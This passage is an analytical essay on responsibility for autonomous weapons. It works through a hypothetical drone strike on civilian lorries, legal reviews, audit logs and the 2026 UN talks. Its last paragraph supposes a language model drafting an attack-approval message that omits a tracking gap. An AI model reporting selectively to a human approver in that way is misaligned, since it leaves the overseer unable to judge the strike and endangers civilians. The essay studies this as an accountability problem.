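Erik Lin-Greenberg tested both possibilities in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), a study in which security professionals played through international crises. They were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but less inclined to escalate after losing a drone. Players in a game don't face voters or grieving families, so the result is only suggestive. It does fit what happened in 2019, when the United States sent a drone close to Iran and Trump decided not to strike back after Iran shot it down. Using drones may therefore make the first use of force easier and escalation after a loss less likely, but this trade-off is a bad one if the side that shoots down the drone misjudges the response.

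### Robots with names

When a drone "sacrifices" itself, its software has compared numbers or followed a path. The word is misleading because a person who makes a sacrifice knowingly gives up something valuable. Brutzman and colleagues warn commanders against treating robots as human-like, and recommend that a commander planning an operation ask what "my human-robot team" is doing, not what "my robots" are doing. The wording affects accountability. "Captain Lee authorised the loss of vehicle 12" identifies the officer who permitted the loss, whom "Vehicle 12 sacrificed itself" leaves out.

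Some soldiers become attached to their robots. Julie Carpenter, a researcher then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists. Some had named their robots, and they described frustration, anger or sadness when one was destroyed. They also said these feelings did not affect their work. That may be true, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and the group was too small to show how common the attachment is. The robots were mostly under remote control, so people can become attached to a machine that does not seem to think for itself.

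A 2007 *Washington Post* article describes a test in Arizona of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another and kept going, as its designer intended, until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. In an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues (2019), people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans when the robot seemed more human. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that designers should avoid giving a face or personality to a machine built to be sacrificed.

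Attachment to a robot can be dangerous if it leads a soldier to go in the robot's place, or to leave cover to recover a damaged one. Commanders can forbid such recoveries in advance and have units practise abandoning robots in training.

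## Who answers for what the behaviours do together

The person responsible is easy to name when an officer orders the loss of one vehicle, but much harder to name when civilians die after a chain of behaviours that different people designed, tested, approved and supervised.

Suppose an armed uncrewed aircraft has orders to find three trucks that are carrying ammunition through a valley, and to attack them if an operator approves:

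1. At 14:05 the aircraft reaches its search area. The commander has drawn the area around a road that families are also using to leave a nearby town.
2. At 14:20 it finds three covered trucks. The operator sees soldiers loading crates of ammunition and confirms the identification.
3. At 14:31 the trucks drive into a wood, where three lorries full of families have stopped to rest.
4. At 14:35 three vehicles leave the wood, and the tracker labels them as the ammunition trucks. Until an update two weeks earlier, the software dropped a track after 30 seconds out of sight. It now keeps one for five minutes.
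5. The aircraft sends a request: "Convoy found again. Approve attack?" The screen shows the picture from 14:20.
6. The operator, who is supervising five other aircraft, taps "yes" after four seconds.
7. The weapon hits the lorries and kills 11 people.

| Step | Possible fault | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the area | The area includes a road that civilians are using | Commander |
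| Find the convoy | "Three covered trucks" also describes civilian lorries | Commander and intelligence staff |
| Lose and regain the track | The old identification passes to new vehicles, and nobody tested for this | Designer, tester and whoever approved the update |
| Ask for guidance | The request leaves out the four-minute gap and shows an old picture | Designer and the officer who approved the weapon |
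| Answer | The operator does not ask for a new picture, and has too many aircraft to supervise | Operator, and the commander who set the workload |
| Strike | Nobody looks at the lorries while the weapon can still turn away | Operator, if there was time |
| The whole attack | The armed forces failed to verify the target | State |

Each of these people can blame someone else. The operator relied on software that reported it was the same convoy. The designer expected the operator to check. The tester ran every test in the contract, but none covered two convoys meeting out of sight. The officer who approved the weapon did so before the update.

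The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Having many people involved makes responsibility harder to trace, but it doesn't divide a fixed amount of blame among them. A careless operator is no less careless because the designer also made a mistake, though the designer's mistake may justify a lighter punishment for the operator.

An investigator would need to find out what each person knew. The designer's case is much worse if engineers had seen labels pass between vehicles in trials and told nobody. The operator's case is worse if instructors had warned that a regained track needs a new picture, but better if headquarters had been pressing crews to approve attacks faster.

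### Can it be nobody's fault?

The convoy case has plenty of people to blame. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, was concerned with the opposite problem. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly answer for the civilians it kills. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army can fight justly only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
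2. Blaming the designers is unfair. If they warned that the weapon might choose wrongly, the buyer accepted the risk. The more the weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less they can predict or control it.
3. Blaming the commander is unfair, because the weapon's choices determine whom it attacks, and the commander's orders do not.
4. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
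5. Nobody else is left to blame, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow's argument is about weapons that make their own choices, so it does not fit the convoy case as it stands, but it fits better if a few details of the case change. Suppose the screen showed a new picture, the operator studied it for a minute, and the testers had tried convoys that met out of sight. Suppose the trained software still mistook the lorries for ammunition trucks, in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the picture misled the operator too. Eleven people would then have died although nobody was careless.

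The first premise is the weakest. Soldiers already kill civilians in accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as when a shell with an undetectable flaw falls short, and few people conclude that all artillery is unjust. Sparrow could reply that a shell does not choose its target, but that difference doesn't explain why a blameless death is acceptable in one case and makes the whole weapon unacceptable in the other. It is easier to defend the more modest premise that an army should not adopt a weapon that makes such deaths more common when the army could have left someone able to prevent them.

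The third premise is also too simple. Someone who lets an untrained guard dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but can still answer for letting it loose. Similarly, a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will attack usually knows that they don't know, and can answer for sending it anyway.

### The reply from command

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School agree with Sparrow that a robot cannot bear moral responsibility, but they look for a solution in how armed forces already treat commanders. Naval leaders often answer for units with which they have little or no direct contact. In their view, anyone who has authority over a unit is responsible for it, whether it consists of people or machines.

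This is fair only if the commander can reasonably foresee the results. The school therefore applies the conditions that a commander would apply to a human subordinate. The robot must be qualified for the task. It must interpret the order and acknowledge it, or report that it cannot carry it out. It must also recognise how the task is going, including whether it has failed. A commander who uses a robot that doesn't meet these conditions is to blame for the results. If the commander had good reason to trust the robot and the product was faulty, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible.

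The reply works well for the original convoy case. The software failed the last condition because it did not detect that its track was no longer reliable. If the commander knew about that weakness, the commander is responsible for using the aircraft in traffic, but if the supplier concealed it, the responsibility is the supplier's.

The school bases liability on what people could reasonably foresee, but it also holds whoever deploys a lethal robot liable for actions that person did not foresee. These claims are in some tension, though they are compatible if the person *should* have foreseen the action. If nobody could have foreseen it, Sparrow's problem still applies.

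Rank also affects what people can foresee. Suppose software selects the wrong vehicle in one attack out of 200, and a force carries out 400 attacks in a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. No operator can tell which attack will go wrong, but the general who approves the campaign can be fairly sure that at least one will. The general should therefore answer for accepting the error rate, and the operator for checking the individual target.

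### Where the reply weakens

The school's researchers assume that robots do exactly what people told them to do, even if that isn't what people meant. This is true of rules a programmer has written. With learned behaviour, engineers choose the training examples and the goal, but training produces a rule that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can read. The engineers are still responsible for their examples, tests and warnings, but they may do all of that well and still miss an error. In a swarm, emergent behaviour can make the result even harder to foresee.

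Updates cause a more ordinary problem by changing behaviour that commanders have come to rely on. The commander's trust in the aircraft came from months of flights with software that dropped a track after 30 seconds. The update changed this but not the aircraft's name, controls or approval certificate, so the commander had no obvious reason to trust it less. Whoever released the update without telling the crews should be responsible for the change, but only if somebody had the job of telling them.

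The third weakness is that an operator can be blamed for something they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

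The convoy's operator, for example, had six aircraft, an old picture and a message that described the lorries as a convoy already known to the crew. People are prone to trust such messages too much. An investigator in a hurry could miss these circumstances by stopping at the "yes" in the log, which has a name and a time beside it. An operator should have to answer for an approval only if the armed forces provided a current picture, enough time to examine it and a real freedom to refuse.

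### When the state owes something and nobody is guilty

Criminal guilt and state responsibility are separate questions that require different evidence. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, one idea considered as a possible basis for consensus in an earlier round of UN talks was that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines".

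To convict the operator of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to show intent. Some international courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A tired operator who honestly believed that the lorries carried ammunition was probably negligent at most. Negligence is rarely enough for a war crime, although a national military court may punish it as a failure of duty.

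The commander's guilt is harder to establish than the school's reply might suggest, because "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and since a machine can't commit one, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent if the operator is innocent. Prosecutors would have to prove the commander directly guilty, for instance of ordering the attack knowing that families were on the road.

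A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where it has broken the rules. Not every civilian death is a violation, however. In the convoy case, the state probably violated its duty to verify the target, because the aircraft could have taken a new picture in seconds. In the version where everyone was careful, there may have been no violation, and the families would depend on the state's goodwill for compensation.

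A US attack in 2015 shows that the two questions can have very different answers. A gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew's coordinates led to an open field, so they relied on a description of the intended building and mistook the nearby hospital for it. The US military found errors by several people and equipment failures, disciplined 16 of its personnel and made payments to victims' families, but it brought no criminal charges. It argued that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent investigation.

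People made those mistakes with a crewed aircraft, so a terrible result can occur without anyone being guilty even when no autonomous software is involved. Such software may make this more common by moving more of the decisions to engineers, whom military courts are less likely to try.

### Does a new behaviour need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

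A legal review of a weapon is different from the judgement a commander must make before each attack. A rifle passes its review even though someone can use it to murder prisoners. The review and the judgement are harder to separate for an autonomous weapon, because its software may carry out part of what the law requires at the moment of attack. Reviewers therefore need to know how well the software performs in the surroundings where the force intends to use it.

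They also need to know when to look again. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has long called for a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires its senior officials to repeat their own review after a substantial change. But someone has to decide what counts as substantial. A reasonable test is whether the change could affect what the weapon attacks, or whether a person can prevent the attack:

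| Change | Why it might matter | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| A new engine with the same speed and range | It affects neither the choice of target nor the operator's control | No |
| Keeping a lost track for five minutes instead of 30 seconds | An identification can pass to other vehicles | Yes |
| Removing the time from pictures on the operator's screen | The operator may approve an attack from an old picture | Yes |
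| New training pictures for the recognition software | The software may now match different vehicles | Yes, unless repeated tests show no relevant change |
| Letting the software learn during a mission | Its behaviour can change after every review | Yes, and the reviewers must limit what it may change |

The second and third changes might each take an engineer five minutes, and neither alters the weapon's physical design. A list of behaviours therefore helps a reviewer, who can tell what to test from "Track now keeps an identification ten times as long" but learns very little from "The aircraft has new software".

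States did not settle the question in their 2026 talks. At a preparatory meeting in September, France listed the legal review of modified systems among the missing elements, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States agreed that experts needed more time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

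### Thirteen dimensions and two kinds of log

A review needs specific questions. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 for the US Navy in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. They worked at CNA, the research organisation that also published Ilachinski's study of autonomy. They drew the questions from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and grouped them into 13 "dimensions" to consider before handing a decision to a machine.

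The questions about the convoy below are illustrations and do not come from the study.

| Dimension | Question about the convoy |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Did engineers and operators mean the same thing by "found again"? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Who was accountable while the trucks were out of sight? |
| Degree of autonomy | Could the crew reduce it when traffic increased? |
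| Necessity of autonomy | What advantage justified the added risk? |
| Command and control | Could anyone stop the weapon after release? |
| Protected persons and objects | Could the aircraft detect families in a lorry? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Who changed the tracking time, and why? |
| Operational audit logs | What was on the operator's screen at 14:35? |
| Human-machine teaming | Did the operator have time to use any judgement? |
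| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did testers try two convoys meeting out of sight? |
| Training and education | Had anyone told the operator about the update? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | When did the commander's information about the road go out of date? |
| Civil and natural rights | Would the same tracking be acceptable in peacetime surveillance? |

Stumborg and colleagues wanted to turn each question into a requirement that a contract could contain and a tester could measure. It is clear whether a supplier has met the requirement "the system shall show how long the target was out of sight", whereas "the weapon must be ethical" is too vague for an engineer to use. They also suggested that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation, but at one minute each, all 565 would take nearly nine and a half hours, which is too long before a patrol. A commander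 needs a short selection for each behaviour, and someone has to be responsible for what it leaves out.

The study recommends keeping two kinds of record. Pre-operational logs cover the period from before purchase until delivery to the fleet, and document where the data, software and hardware came from, who worked on them and what processes they went through. Operational logs record a mission's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes. An investigator could use the pre-operational logs to find out who lengthened the tracking time, and the operational logs to find out that the operator answered in four seconds.

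Both kinds are necessary, and a gap between them could hide the cause. The first ends at delivery, but the convoy's update came afterwards. The armed forces would need to extend the first kind to cover every later change, and record the software version in each mission log. A weapon also destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them beforehand, which is impossible under jamming. The force under investigation usually owns the logs, so an outside investigator may never see them.

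### How much control is meaningful?

The convoy's operator was formally in the loop but had very little control. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude that kind of approval. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, argued in a March statement to UN delegates that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons.

The United States prefers to speak of human judgement. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, it argued that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This argument has some force, because a missile that corrects its own course takes control away from a person but is more likely to hit what that person meant to hit. In March 2026 the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead,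 which other delegations considered too weak. Good faith would be a poor standard for the convoy, because the operator honestly believed that the lorries carried ammunition.

Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. According to the United Nations transcript of the expert group's last day, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use.

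Delegates describing the text the group adopted generally spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" clearly applies to the judgement but only arguably to the control. France interpreted the text as confirming that humans exercise control over the systems. States that could not agree on "meaningful human control" will probably argue about this difference later.

The group's chair made another compromise over how well people must understand these weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, he explained that the draft had been changed from ensuring an understanding, which is difficult, to ensuring that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". An engineer could have understood the convoy software by studying the logs for an afternoon, but the operator who had to decide whether to attack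 did not understand it.

### The talks of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

An expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. The text, which does not bind any state, characterises the weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and covers prohibitions, human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and accountability.

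According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final compromise dropped design and development, ethical considerations, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In the convoy case, an investigator would look to these omitted parts for the designer's share of the responsibility. The accountability measures that remain are useful, but without traceability it may be difficult to prove who failed to meet them.

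The main participants were still far apart. Most of the positions of states in the table come from the preparatory meeting in September.

| State or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Work out in detail how existing law applies, with several more years of expert meetings and voluntary exchanges on what states do |
| Russia | Existing law is enough. There is no convincing case for new prohibitions, and the weapons could reduce harm |
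| China | Keep developing rules within the convention, with a next step that everyone accepts |
| India | Continue discussions, avoid stigmatising the technology, and allow for states' different security situations |
| United Kingdom | Build on the report in a way that keeps broad support and draws on legal, military and technical expertise |
| France | Prohibit some systems and regulate others. Negotiations are acceptable, but so is another mandate that can win consensus |
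| Austria | Humans must always remain in control. Start negotiations, because more discussion will not settle the open questions |
| Türkiye | The group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement |
| ICRC | Binding rules that prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots | Prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict other autonomous systems |

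The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Instead, the parties agreed on a two-year mandate under which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

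Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua.

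The new mandate improves on a mandate only to discuss the subject, because the parties have agreed that the result should be an instrument. But Russia and the United States can still block one under the consensus rule.

### Weapons, uses or functions?

A rule can apply to a type of weapon, to a way of using it or to one of its functions. The United States (2020) pointed out that under the Pentagon's definitions, the same tank-hunting missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether an operator picks the tank.

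The 2026 text begins with what a weapon can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the same expert group, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. "Combination" is a useful term because it could cover a kill chain split between several drones. On the last day of the talks, the chair recorded that the characterisation depends on a system's capability, not the purpose it was designed for.

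Whether a weapon falls within the characterisation still depends on how people use it. The chair, like the Pentagon's directive, distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a category within which the system picks its own, and only the second brings a weapon within the characterisation. If the commander had ordered the aircraft to attack any ammunition convoy in the valley, it would have qualified. But the operator had chosen three particular trucks and then approved the strike, so a lawyer could argue that no autonomous weapon was involved, even though the software had substituted different vehicles.

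The ICRC's proposals would cover some cases in a way that depends less on who selected the target. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to "military objectives by nature". Tanks and missile launchers qualify because they are inherently military. An ordinary lorry becomes a target only through its use, for example when it carries ammunition. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a convoy of ordinary lorries, even if the software had followed the right ones. The rule would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets, but those are the ones that software is most likely to confuse with civilian vehicles.

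A rule based on functions could go further. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, notes that path planning for a robot is generally uncontroversial, while using facial recognition to identify human targets is deeply controversial. Conn also warns that lawyers who look only for autonomous weapons may overlook software that advises people, even if its use leads to many more civilian deaths.

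This approach is better for the convoy, because a rule that an identification lapses when vehicles meet out of sight would apply to any kind of weapon. Functions are harder to write into a treaty, because there are many and software engineers can rename or combine them. A treaty could still require each state to review the functions that help determine whom a weapon attacks, and leave the detailed limits to orders that the state can change as quickly as the software.

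### Terms set by AI developers

Some suppliers of general AI models have put limits in their contracts on what the models may be used to do. Anthropic's ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons was part of its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which, according to press reports, stipulated that OpenAI's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required.

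Anthropic's prohibition applied whether or not the government required human oversight. OpenAI's, as the press described it, applies only if another rule requires such oversight, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A company can lose a contract, or change its terms, much more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

Neither condition clearly covers the convoy case. Suppose a language model had written the message "Convoy found again. Approve attack?" and left out the four minutes in the wood. The model would not have directed the weapon, and a human would have approved the strike.
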